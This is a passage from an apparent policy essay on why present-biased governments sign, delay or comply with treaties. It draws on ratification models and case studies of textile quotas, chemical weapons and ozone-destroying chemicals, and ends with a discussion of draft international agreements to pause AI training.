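Later votes on laws and budgets can reopen the decision. If a state needs a new law to carry out its duty and the legislature votes on that law at date 2, the legislators value carrying out the duty at −0.69, so they have a reason to refuse even though they ratified the treaty. They would do better to pass the law when they ratify and give it a later effective date. For an AI pause, a yearly vote on funding for inspectors would create the same problem each time.

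A later start helps only if the ratifier objects to the timing. A legislature that values the benefit at 10 instead of 14 will refuse both an immediate start (−3.35) and a later one (−0.33). The gap between ratification and the start of the obligation must also be long enough. If the present lasts as long as a term in office, a duty that begins six months after ratification may still fall within it.

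No one appears to have published a model of a quasi-hyperbolic ratifier. The three-date result is an inference from the β-δ formula, and existing models of ratification neither confirm nor contradict it.

### Putting off the vote

Ratification is an immediate burden because it takes legislative time. Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, show that the United States may delay or refuse ratification even when domestic actors seem to favour a treaty. Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, cites Cazals and Sauquet's finding that states often delay costly ratifications of environmental treaties until after elections.

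Suppose holding the vote costs the legislature 0.5. A present-biased legislature counts the cost of a vote next period as only 0.33, so it would rather wait. If the treaty sets a fixed due date, a sophisticated legislature waits until the last period before that date and then ratifies, because it knows its successor would refuse. A naive legislature expects its successor to ratify, so it waits once more and reaches the due date without having voted.

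A treaty could instead start each state's duty one period after that state ratifies. The legislature would then never face an immediate duty, but it could postpone the duty by delaying the vote. Ratifying now would be worth 1.69 to the legislature, and ratifying next period would be worth 1.75. A sophisticated legislature would wait at most one period, because waiting two is worth only 1.66, but a naive one could wait indefinitely. The duty might therefore never begin, whereas the risk with a fixed start date is that the state has not ratified by then.

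### Entry-into-force thresholds

Requiring a set number of ratifications before a treaty enters into force can discourage free-riding. In the earlier example of two governments, each government that restrains itself loses 10 and gives both governments 7 one period later. If the duty begins in the next period and the partner will act regardless, ratifying is worth −2.23 to a state with β = 0.7. If neither has a duty until both ratify, ratifying is worth +2.19, because a state that refuses also loses its partner's restraint.

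But a threshold can also deter the last state needed to reach it. If duties begin as soon as the treaty enters into force, a state that ratifies early accepts a duty that starts later. The last state needed would trigger the duty immediately by ratifying, so it values ratifying at −0.69 and refuses. A treaty that needs 20 ratifications could stop at 19. The second state to ratify a two-state pact is in the same position. A waiting period between the last required ratification and the start of the duty removes this obstacle.

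Thresholds also make the gap between signature and entry into force long and hard to predict. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 parties, including developed countries that accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States declined to ratify, the others could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, which ratified in late 2004. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Its first emission limits applied to 2008–2012, so they began almost three years after entry into force. If they had been set to begin in 2004, the same delay would have left no time between entry into force and the start date.

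The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets a much harder condition. It can take effect only after all 44 states on a fixed list, including the United States and China, ratify it, and it has never entered into force.

### Negotiating with an uncertain ratifier

Negotiators can also win over a reluctant ratifier by asking for a smaller commitment. Köke and Lange (2017), in *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints*, model negotiators who are unsure of the deciding voter's preferences. As this uncertainty grows, the best level of commitment does not consistently rise or fall.

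Suppose a commitment of size q costs q²/2 and the negotiators value its benefit at q, so their preferred size is 1. The deciding voter values the benefit of each unit at an amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a certain margin of 0.4. This voter accepts any commitment whose size is at most twice that amount.

| Margin of uncertainty | Best commitment to propose | Chance of ratification |
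|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 100% |
| ±0.1 | 0.60 | 100% |
| ±0.2 | 0.49 | 89% |
| ±0.5 | 0.63 | 58% |
| ±2 | 0.87 | 49% |

Negotiators ask for less when ratification is slightly uncertain, to make it more likely, but move back towards the commitment they prefer when it is very uncertain, because asking for less then barely improves the chance of ratification. Köke and Lange also find that ratification constraints can bring more countries into negotiations than most models predict and increase the gains from stable agreements.

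In this example, present bias would make an immediate duty harder to ratify. If the benefit comes one period after the cost, a voter with β = 0.7 counts only 70 percent of the benefit, ignoring δ. Without uncertainty, the largest commitment the voter accepts falls from 0.80 to 0.56. Delaying the duty until after the vote raises that limit back to 0.80, so negotiators can obtain ratification without weakening the commitment.

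### Signing what a successor may reject

Signing can be worthwhile even if ratification is unlikely. In the three-date example, a treaty with a 10 percent chance of ratification is worth 0.21 to the signatory, and the value is never negative, however small the chance. Unless negotiation is costly or a failed ratification damages the country's reputation, a present-biased government will sign treaties that its successors will probably reject. Battaglini and Harstad report that the United States signed 11 environmental agreements between 1989 and 2011 that it had not ratified by 2016.

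They attribute this pattern to electoral advantage. During the Kyoto negotiations, the American delegation at first aimed to return emissions to their 1990 level. Vice President Al Gore then pushed it to accept a cut of 7 percent, although the Senate was unlikely to approve. On their account, Gore expected climate policy to win votes in the 2000 presidential election and backed a treaty that might be ratified only if he won. George W. Bush won and abandoned ratification. In Australia, a conservative government signed the protocol in 1998 but did not ratify it. A Labor government did so in 2007.

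The American case fits present bias equally well. The Kyoto limits were to begin in 2008, seven years after the Clinton administration had to leave office, so it could promise cuts that later administrations would have to make. Telling the explanations apart would require a case in which a government signed a treaty that could not help it win an election.

Spycher separates ratification from compliance. In her model, a government negotiates a treaty with another country, an election follows, the winner decides whether to ratify, and both countries then choose their emissions. A green party again competes with a brown one for the median voter's support. The government can design a treaty that either party would ratify, or one that only one party would ratify, so that voters see a difference between them.

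A treaty that both parties would ratify is much harder for a green government to design. In Spycher's main numerical example, both parties would ratify some treaty proposed by a green government only if their concern for the environment is within about 20 percent of the median voter's. For a brown government's proposals, the limit is 79 percent. Spycher (2026) concludes in the abstract of the latest version that, to secure ratification, green governments must severely limit their ambitions, while brown ones can shift some of the burden abroad.

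A government may also sign a treaty to constrain its rival. Harstad and Kessler describe a 2022 version of Spycher's work on the "treaty as a trap", in which a brown government improves its chance of re-election by negotiating an unpopular treaty that only a green successor would ratify. The 2024 version has a similar "insurance treaty", but it lowers the government's chance of re-election from 55 to 54.85 percent. The brown government accepts this because the treaty would restrain a green successor's climate policy. In the numerical example, a green government would emit 90.5 percent of the country's no-policy emissions if it acted alone, but 97.1 percent if it ratified the treaty.

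This strategy works only if the green party cannot cut emissions further than the treaty requires and the other country does not anticipate the election. Spycher finds that if the other country foresaw a possible change of government, it would refuse the insurance treaty, because it would rather wait for the green party to cut emissions on its own.

Köke and Lange, Battaglini and Harstad, and Spycher leave discounting out of their payoffs. In their models, ratifiers refuse because they value the treaty differently from the signatories, so a later start would not persuade them. A present-biased ratifier may value the treaty exactly as the signatory did and refuse only because time has passed since signing. Real legislatures probably refuse for both reasons, and a later start removes only the second reason.

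### Approval and withdrawal in the United States

The United States could approve a pact with China in several ways. Under the Constitution's treaty procedure, two-thirds of the senators present (67 if all 100 attend) must consent before the president can ratify. Congress can instead approve an agreement by majority vote in both houses. The president can also conclude an executive agreement alone, relying on presidential powers or existing law, as the Obama administration did when it joined the Paris Agreement.

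The Senate route is the hardest to complete. A treaty may never reach a vote, as with the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention did not even get a committee vote under Obama, despite support from military leaders and a Democratic majority in the Senate, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty, Which the Senate Must Oppose*, a paper that opposes the convention.

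An executive agreement does not need the Senate's consent, but it may still need legislation. An AI pause would have to restrain private companies, and a president needs legal authority to do that. If existing statutes did not provide it, both houses of Congress would have to pass a new one, and the three-date result suggests that they should do so well before the due date.

In the United States, leaving a treaty is easier than joining one. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, as Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide whether a president may do this. Congress tried to prevent it for NATO with a 2023 law that forbids the president to withdraw without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested the law.

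| American route | Who must approve | Who can end it | How the country could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators present | In practice, the president | Possibly a new Senate vote, though lawyers disagree |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and majorities in both houses | Probably the president | Possibly a new vote in both houses |
| Executive agreement | President | President | President alone |

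Senate consent and executive agreement differ more in how easily a later president can rejoin than in how easily a president can leave. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Easy re-entry makes a strict fixed mandate harder to sustain. This suggests that Senate consent could support a stricter AI pause than an executive agreement could, because a president who left would have less reason to expect a successor to rejoin.

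A statute gives further protection because leaving a treaty does not repeal the laws that Congress passed to carry it out. Repeal requires a vote in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A president could still enforce the law weakly.

### Approval and withdrawal in China

In China, the State Council, the central government's cabinet, negotiates and concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". Under the 1990 treaty-procedure law, these include political treaties and treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, so an AI pause would probably need a vote. The State Council can approve many less important agreements itself.

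The Standing Committee decides by a majority of its members and usually meets every two months. It approved the Paris Agreement in September 2016, less than five months after China signed. It can pass most laws itself, so it could ratify a pause and enact the necessary rules in the same session. Because it follows the Communist Party leadership, it is unlikely to reject a treaty that the leadership still supports. But the leadership can leave a treaty unratified, as it has done with the nuclear test ban.

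Withdrawal follows the same procedure as approval, so the Standing Committee would have to vote to leave a treaty it had ratified. This is a stricter formal requirement than American presidents have observed in practice. But it would do little to restrain a leadership that had changed its mind, since that leadership could get a vote to withdraw as easily as it had got the vote to join.

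## What does the record of treaties show?

The patterns in which states join treaties are consistent with governments wanting to bind their successors, but each pattern can also be explained without present bias. States have a mixed record of meeting obligations that begin later. Rich countries ended their textile quotas on the promised day, and developing countries gave up the main ozone-destroying chemicals almost on schedule, but Russia and the United States finished destroying their chemical weapons years after their treaty's final deadline.

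### Do democracies sign more treaties?

If rotation in office makes governments present-biased, countries with competitive elections have more reason to bind their successors. Battaglini and Harstad tested whether democracies sign more environmental treaties. The 2016 version of their study covers 151 countries and 31 major treaties from 1976 to 2001. For each country and treaty, they recorded whether the country signed within five years of the treaty's opening, and estimated how democracy changed the odds of signing.

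Among countries facing the same treaty, democracy roughly doubled the odds of signing. In comparisons of the same country under different regimes, it raised the odds by about half. By the second estimate, an autocracy with a 30 percent chance of signing a treaty would have a 39 percent chance as a democracy. None of the estimates adjusts for both country and treaty. Many countries became democratic during these years, so the second estimate is too high if later treaties were also more popular.

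The simplest explanation that doesn't involve present bias is that voters want the benefits of cooperation and can remove leaders who fail to deliver them. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* argues that voters' control over leaders affects trade cooperation in this way. Battaglini and Harstad instead argue that incumbents sign weak treaties to win elections.

They also looked at what happened after signature, using seven air-pollution treaties and the carbon dioxide emissions of 143 countries from 1960 to 2011. After adjusting for fixed differences between countries, they found that each additional treaty was associated with emissions about 16 percent lower in non-democracies but only 5 percent lower in democracies. This is more consistent with weak treaties than with treaties that successfully bind later governments. The result is fragile, though, because without the adjustment the pattern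 reverses and treaties appear to work better in democracies.

The link between democracy and cooperation may also hold only in some periods. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues examined memberships of international organizations from 1816 to 2023 in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (2025). More democratic states belonged to more organizations over the whole period, but the link came from two waves of democratization, one in the 1940s and 1950s and the other from the 1970s to the 1990s. It generally did not hold before 1945, between the waves, or after 2000. Elections rotate parties in office in every period, so a theory based on rotation alone would predict a steadier link. The treaties Battaglini and Harstad studied fall almost entirely within the second wave.

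### Do new democracies join to protect their reforms?

Mansfield and Pevehouse (2006), in *Democratization and International Organizations*, argue that leaders of new democracies have trouble convincing anyone that reforms will last, and that joining an international organization raises the penalty for reversing them. When Greece was about to join the European Community, its foreign minister said would-be dictators would know that abolishing democracy meant immediate ostracism. In 1996, members of the South American trade bloc Mercosur helped stop a coup in Paraguay by threatening heavy penalties.

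Their data cover 1965 to 2000. They classed each state as an autocracy, a democracy or something in between, and counted it as democratizing if it had moved towards democracy over the previous five years. Democratizing states gained memberships about 20 percent faster than states whose regime had not changed, and nearly 40 percent faster than states moving towards autocracy. The average state gained 1.1 memberships a year, so the estimated effect is about one extra membership every four or five years.

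Several further results fit the idea of commitment. Democratizing states tended to join organizations with more democratic members, which are more likely to enforce conditions, and were less likely to slide back from democracy after joining them. Mansfield and Pevehouse also tested whether new memberships led to democratization, rather than the reverse, and found no evidence that they did. Harstad and Kessler report that a follow-up study, *Democratization and the Varieties of International Organizations* (2008), found new democracies especially likely to join environmental organizations.

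Other studies support parts of this account. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, argue that new democracies can benefit from the loss of freedom that comes with joining a human rights institution, because it locks in liberal policies. But Fairley and colleagues cite later work that found democratizing states were more likely to found new organizations, though not to join existing ones.

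A reformer without present bias (β = 1) still has good reason to lock in reforms if they fear a coup or an election victory by opponents of reform. Harstad and Kessler acknowledge a similar motive when a green government expects a brown successor. The timing in the data also favours fear of reversal as the explanation. Mansfield and Pevehouse found that states join most readily just after becoming democratic and less readily as the democracy ages. Fear of a return to dictatorship fades over that time, but a bias caused by rotation should persist because parties in mature democracies still alternate in power.

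### Did trade rules help the United States commit?

The clearest attempt to compare decisions with and without a commitment device concerns the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy*, Staiger and Tabellini (1991) compared two ways the American government decided whether to protect an industry from imports. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, the government chose which products to exempt from a general formula for cutting tariffs, and it could not easily reconsider the cuts once it had agreed to them. Under the "escape clause" in American trade law, it could decide on temporary protection case by case after imports had harmed an industry.

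Their theory explains why this difference should matter. Suppose cheap imports reduce wages in one industry, and its workers must decide whether to move to another. If the government sets the tariff before they decide, it considers that a high tariff will keep workers in a declining industry. If it sets the tariff afterward, the tariff can no longer affect their choice, so the government has less reason to keep it low. Workers expect this and are more likely to stay. The government would therefore like to commit to a tariff in advance.

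In *Do GATT Rules Help Governments Make Domestic Commitments?*, Staiger and Tabellini (1999) found evidence that GATT rules helped the American government make commitments to its own private sector that it could not have made without them. This is more direct evidence of self-commitment than a count of treaty signatures, because the study compares similar decisions by one government under two sets of rules.

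The inconsistency in this case comes from the order in which the government and the workers act. A government with no present bias (β = 1) would face it too, so the study supports the claim that treaties can bind governments at home, but not that present bias is why they need binding. The two procedures may also differ in purpose. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* interprets escape clauses as a way to handle political pressures that governments cannot predict when they negotiate. If so, escape-clause cases will tend to be those in which pressure for protection has risen unexpectedly.

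### Why did so many states join the Ramsar Convention?

The Ramsar Convention of 1971, which protects wetlands, is Harstad and Kessler's main example of a fixed-mandate treaty because its duties hardly depend on how many states belong. A new member must place at least one of its wetlands on an international list and look after it. Harstad and Kessler count 23 signatories when the convention took effect in 1975 and 172 parties by 2024. Members had listed more than 2,400 sites, covering over 2.5 million square kilometres.

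The standard participation game cannot explain this growth, because existing members do not promise more when another state joins. In Harstad and Kessler's account, a government joins to stop its successors from draining wetlands that mainly benefit its own country. Their model closely matches the treaty's low spillovers between countries and the fixed duty of its members.

But a state may also have joined because membership required little of it. It chooses which wetland to list, so it can pick one it already protects. The model predicts that unbiased states will refuse only a mandate that requires more than business as usual, and for many members this mandate may not. Members also receive advice, some financial support and international recognition. States have listed about 14 sites each on average, far more than the minimum, but a desire for recognition would also explain that.

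The convention also binds later governments only weakly. A government can remove a site from the list, or shrink it, by citing an "urgent national interest", though it is then supposed to make up for the loss elsewhere. No other member can impose a penalty. The number of members is much weaker support for self-commitment than evidence would be that governments list wetlands under threat from development, and that listed sites then survive changes of government better than similar unlisted ones.

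Harstad and Kessler's other example, a convention on sea turtles in the Americas, has grown only from 11 to 16 members since 2001. Its members may also be motivated by trade, because American law restricts shrimp imports from countries whose fleets do not protect turtles.

### Textile quotas: promised in 1994, due by 2005

Present bias also predicts that governments will readily accept an obligation that begins later and then balk when it falls due, a pattern familiar from distant climate targets. The textile trade was a likely place for this to happen. From 1961, the United States, European countries and others limited imports of cloth and clothing from poorer countries under a series of supposedly temporary arrangements, which governments renewed or replaced each time one was due to expire.

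The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, which governments signed in 1994 as part of the founding of the WTO, was meant to end this. Importers had to bring textile products under normal trade rules in four steps, measured as a share of their 1990 import volume:

| Date | Share of imports freed from the special rules |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1995 | 16% |
| 1 January 1998 | 17% |
| 1 January 2002 | 18% |
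| 1 January 2005 | the remaining 49% |

Each importer chose which products to free first from a list that included many that had never been under quota. The United States and the European Union mostly chose those, so they met their early targets while keeping most of their quotas. The remaining quotas grew faster than before. A quota that had been growing by 6 percent a year would have reached 2.3 times its original size by the end of 2004, compared with 1.8 times at the old rate.

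The American government planned this delay. In 1995, it published the list of products it would free from restrictions at each later stage, with the most sensitive clothing last. The treaty allowed this, and a present-biased government would have done it, but so would an unbiased government that wanted to give its factories and workers as long as possible to adjust.

When the final date came, the importers complied. Textile industry groups had campaigned in 2004 for an extension, but the agreement ruled one out, and exporting countries would have had to consent to any change. If an importer had kept its quotas, exporting countries could have taken it to the WTO, which can authorize trade retaliation. The threat was credible because Costa Rica, India and Pakistan had each won a case against American textile restrictions. Developing countries had accepted rules on patents and copyright in the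 same package of agreements, partly in exchange for the end of the quotas.

China joined the WTO in 2001, after the agreement was made, and so gained the right to quota-free trade in 2005. In the first quarter of that year, the United States imported more than ten times as many cotton trousers from China as a year earlier. The European Union and the United States then negotiated new limits on Chinese clothing, which lasted until the end of 2007 in the EU and 2008 in the US. A special safeguard that China had accepted as a condition of joining the WTO allowed them to do this. The importers kept their promise to most exporters but delayed its full effect for the largest one. This was at most a partial preference reversal, because they had secured the safeguard in advance and used it after a sudden rise in imports.

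### Chemical weapons: promised in 1993, due by 2007

In January 1993, 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention within three days of its opening. Signing was easy for most of them because they had no chemical weapons. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine tenths of all the stocks members have declared.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their most dangerous chemical weapons. Members had to destroy 1 percent by 2000, 20 percent by 2002 and 45 percent by 2004. They could jointly extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012.

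Russia destroyed the first 1 percent of its stock only in 2003 and reached 20 percent in 2007. The United States passed 45 percent in the middle of 2007, after the original date for finishing. Both obtained the full extension, to April 2012, but by then the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stock and Russia about 60 percent. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. South Korea, India and Albania, which had much smaller stocks, finished between 2007 and 2009.

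Verification was unusually good. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty, watched the destruction on site, so the members knew how late the two countries were. They could suspend a late state's rights or refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, but they did neither. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let destruction continue past the deadline, on condition that the late states set new dates and reported their progress.

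This resembles the joint waiver that two present-biased governments would agree to when their obligations come due at the same time. The United States and Russia were both late, so neither could easily insist that the other finish on time. But the other members also had little to gain from a penalty, since both countries were still destroying weapons and a dispute might have stopped them.

The strongest sign of a preference reversal comes from American domestic law. In 1985, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, Congress ordered the army to destroy almost all of its chemical weapons stockpile by September 1994. It later moved the date to 1997, then 1999, then 2004. A naive present-biased government would likewise set a firm date each time and then replace it.

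But the costs had also changed. In the mid-1980s the army estimated a cost of about 2 billion dollars, and the final bill was around 40 billion. Communities near the storage sites opposed incineration, and in 1996 Congress told the army to study other methods for two of them, in Colorado and Kentucky. These held the last tenth of the stockpile, and their plants began work only in 2015 and 2019. Russia had to start its programme during an economic crisis, and relied partly on money from the United States, Germany and other countries. A government with no present bias might also have slowed down in these conditions.

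Syria had a much shorter deadline. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, and the Security Council told it to give up its chemical weapons by the middle of 2014. Other countries provided the ships, the equipment and most of the money. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. The threat and the outside help sped up the destruction of what Syria declared, but the government evidently did not declare everything it had. Investigators later found that it had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

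### Ozone-destroying chemicals: promised from 1987, due by 2010

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which factories used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It gave developing countries with low consumption a ten-year grace period. The delay alone did not persuade China and India, the two most populous countries, to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members agreed in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of compliance.

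After the members tightened the rules, developing countries had to freeze their CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses such as asthma inhalers. Some countries missed an interim target and agreed on a plan to catch up. As a group, developing countries cut consumption from well over 100,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s to almost nothing in 2010. China ended nearly all its remaining CFC production in 2007, two and a half years early.

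A drawback of the grace period was that a country could raise its later limits by consuming more in 1995–1997, because the limits were percentages of its average consumption in those years. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, describe a similar danger in climate policy, where producers may extract more fossil fuel before an announced limit begins. They report that high extraction costs and limited capacity often keep this effect small.

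By the due date, compliance had become much cheaper. Rich countries had stopped using most CFCs in 1996, so manufacturers had already developed substitutes, and companies that exported refrigerators had to use them anyway. Richer members had also paid well over 2 billion dollars into the fund, which had paid for new equipment in factories across the developing world.

Such payments can overcome present bias because they arrive at about the same time as the cost. The measure that costs 10 and yields 14 a period later is worth −0.69 on its due date to a government with β = 0.7. A payment of 0.69 on that date, 7 percent of the cost, is enough to make it comply. If the payment comes one period later, it must be 1.04. But a subsidy also makes compliance more attractive to an unbiased government, so the fund's success is not evidence that its recipients were biased.

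The members could also punish delay. The protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, and its compliance procedure lets members suspend a state's rights, including its access to funding. Battaglini and Harstad point out that most environmental treaties lack such enforcement. In practice, the protocol's members nearly always responded to missed targets with help and a new timetable.

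Verification relied mainly on what governments reported, so it could miss unreported production. In 2018, scientists showed from atmospheric measurements that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again within about two years.

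In 2007, the members also brought forward the phase-out of a second group of chemicals, HCFCs, in developing countries from 2040 to 2030. This is hard to reconcile with a strong present bias, because governments that wanted to put off costs would not usually move a deadline closer. However, the earliest new limit, a freeze in 2013, was still six years away.

### What separated success from delay?

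| | Textile quotas | Chemical weapons | CFCs in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | On time, with new limits on China | 5 and 11 years after the extended deadline | Almost entirely on time |
| Penalties | Trade retaliation, which exporters could seek alone | Available but unused | Available but seldom used |
| Outside funding | None | Some for Russia | Most of the extra cost |
| Verification | Quotas were public | Inspectors on site | Mostly governments' own reports |
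| Cost by the due date | Higher, because of Chinese competition | Far higher | Lower |
| If the government did nothing | Quotas expired | Weapons remained | Factories could go on using CFCs |

Verification does not explain why some treaties succeeded and others were delayed, since the treaty with the best inspections had the worst delays. Other members could see from the inspections that Russia and the United States were late, but were not willing to act.

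Differences in cost fit the outcomes better. In the example, a government with β = 0.7 will carry out the measure without a penalty if its cost falls from 10 to below 9.31, which resembles what happened with CFCs. If the cost rises above 13.3, even an unbiased government will not want the measure, which may describe the most expensive part of the chemical weapons programme. Funding also helps by reducing the cost to the government that has to act, but the long delay in the United States shows that money was not enough on its own.

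Textiles are the exception, because importers complied even though the cost to their industries had risen and nobody compensated them. Two features help explain this. An injured exporter could bring a case without first persuading the other members to punish anyone. Importers could also comply by doing nothing, since the quotas would expire unless governments agreed to replace them. The earlier arrangements had expiry dates too, but they left governments free to negotiate renewals, which governments did for more than thirty years.

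By contrast, a government destroying chemical weapons had to build plants, obtain permits and find money in one budget after another. The government of the day could put off part of the cost at each budget.

### How much the record can prove

Three cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. They differ in several ways at once, so more than one explanation fits them. All three are also well-known treaties that governments took seriously, and less prominent treaties may have a worse record.

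States choose which treaties to join and help write the duties they accept. A government that expects a duty to be too burdensome will stay out or ask for weaker terms, so a good record of compliance may mean only that the treaty required little. This problem also affects the statistical studies, since a country may become democratic and sign more treaties for the same reason, such as a wish for closer ties with the West.

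No study described here measures any government's β. Researchers observe whether a government signed, delayed or complied, and present bias is one of several possible reasons. To identify it, they would need to know what the government wanted at signature and on the due date, and to show that nothing else had changed in between. The American deadlines for destroying chemical weapons come closest to meeting these conditions, but the estimated cost was rising throughout.

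A more practical test would compare democracies with different rates of government turnover. Harstad and Kessler's model predicts that those whose governments change more often will join more fixed-mandate treaties, especially on problems that mostly harm the country itself. Battaglini and Harstad's data on regimes cannot test this, because a country can change its government at every election without changing its regime.

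### Automatic rules and independent authorities

If governments tend to put off costly decisions, one remedy is to leave them fewer decisions to make. In *Automaticity and delegation in climate targets*, Frame and von Stein (2021) discuss policies that adjust automatically, such as a retirement age tied to life expectancy. They argue that automatic rules usually need an independent authority to run them, and recommend combining the two in climate policy.

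An independent authority matters because somebody has to decide what a rule requires, and because a government can suspend a rule it administers itself. In the best-known example, an elected government sets an inflation goal and the central bank decides how to meet it. Sprinz and Tørstad note that governments have delegated much less authority in climate and biodiversity policy, and that even the European Union has never created an autonomous regulator for climate or the environment.

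The textile agreement combined an automatic end date with independent panels to judge disputes. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can instead vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers. Expert panels advise them on which substitutes are available and what they cost. The tighter schedule then binds every member without a new round of ratification, so legislatures have fewer chances to put off a decision, although governments still cast the votes.

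The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention delegated inspection but kept the power to excuse delay, so the states that were late helped decide the consequences. An independent body with the power to refuse extensions might have made the deadline more credible. But Russia and the United States, which held nearly all the weapons the treaty was meant to destroy, would have had to agree to such a body in 1993.

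## Which proposals for an AI pause ask states to act later?

Few of the leading proposals for an AI pause would have states promise now to stop on a later date. The most detailed draft treaty would halt large-scale AI training as soon as it took effect. Some other proposals would slow development each time a company builds a much stronger model, and others would only prepare the means to slow it. As of early December 2026, no government has accepted a duty to pause AI development.

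The proposals also differ in whom they would bind. A treaty binds states to one another. A domestic law binds companies under one government, which can repeal it without other governments' consent. A company's promise binds only that company, usually for as long as it chooses.

### A draft treaty that would begin at once

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most complete draft agreement for states to sign, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They released it in November 2025 and later published it in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable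 of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would set policy and could veto the recommendations of a technical body. Scher and colleagues want nearly every other state to join. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Each member would have to prevent all work towards superintelligence within its jurisdiction, whether by private companies or the state.

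The main limits apply to training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and computing capacity in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and must use approved methods |
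| Training a new model with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in monitored facilities |

Some models already in public use exceed the limit for new ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times as many as the draft would allow. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train larger successors. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, since models could otherwise improve without using more computing power. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough that governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

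The costs would therefore start early. Members would give up the benefits of more capable AI and impose losses on industry and financial markets, and the United States would give up its technological lead. The treaty is meant to prevent a disaster that would come at an unknown future date. A present-biased government dislikes bearing early costs for later benefits.

The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues leave the exact terms for lifting it open, but suggest several conditions, including that researchers have solved problems of alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) over a period of years, and that experts agree the methods would work on superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

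A state that left the treaty would be treated as an outsider. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could also impose sanctions on a state that pursued superintelligence and, if sanctions failed, disrupt its work. Unlike the members in Harstad and Kessler's model, the remaining members would keep their own limits and act directly against the state that left.

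That threat would be weaker against the United States or China than against a small state. The draft also leaves existing chips in place, so a country with many of them could resume training quickly. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their draft, but they chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using today's AI.

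### Why its authors reject a later start

Scher and colleagues reject the option of pausing later. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so they want limits in place well before that point. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which would require more intrusive checks. Waiting would also let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities.

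Better training methods make waiting costly too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. The largest cluster of chips that the draft would leave unmonitored could perform 10^24 operations in about two years at full speed. If training methods kept improving at the same rate before the treaty began, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model much sooner:

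| Years before the treaty begins | Operations needed to match 10^24 today | Time on the largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

A treaty that began in five years could set lower limits, but inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them. The table extends a past average rate of progress, but future progress could be slower or faster. For example, Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought roughly two years' worth of progress.

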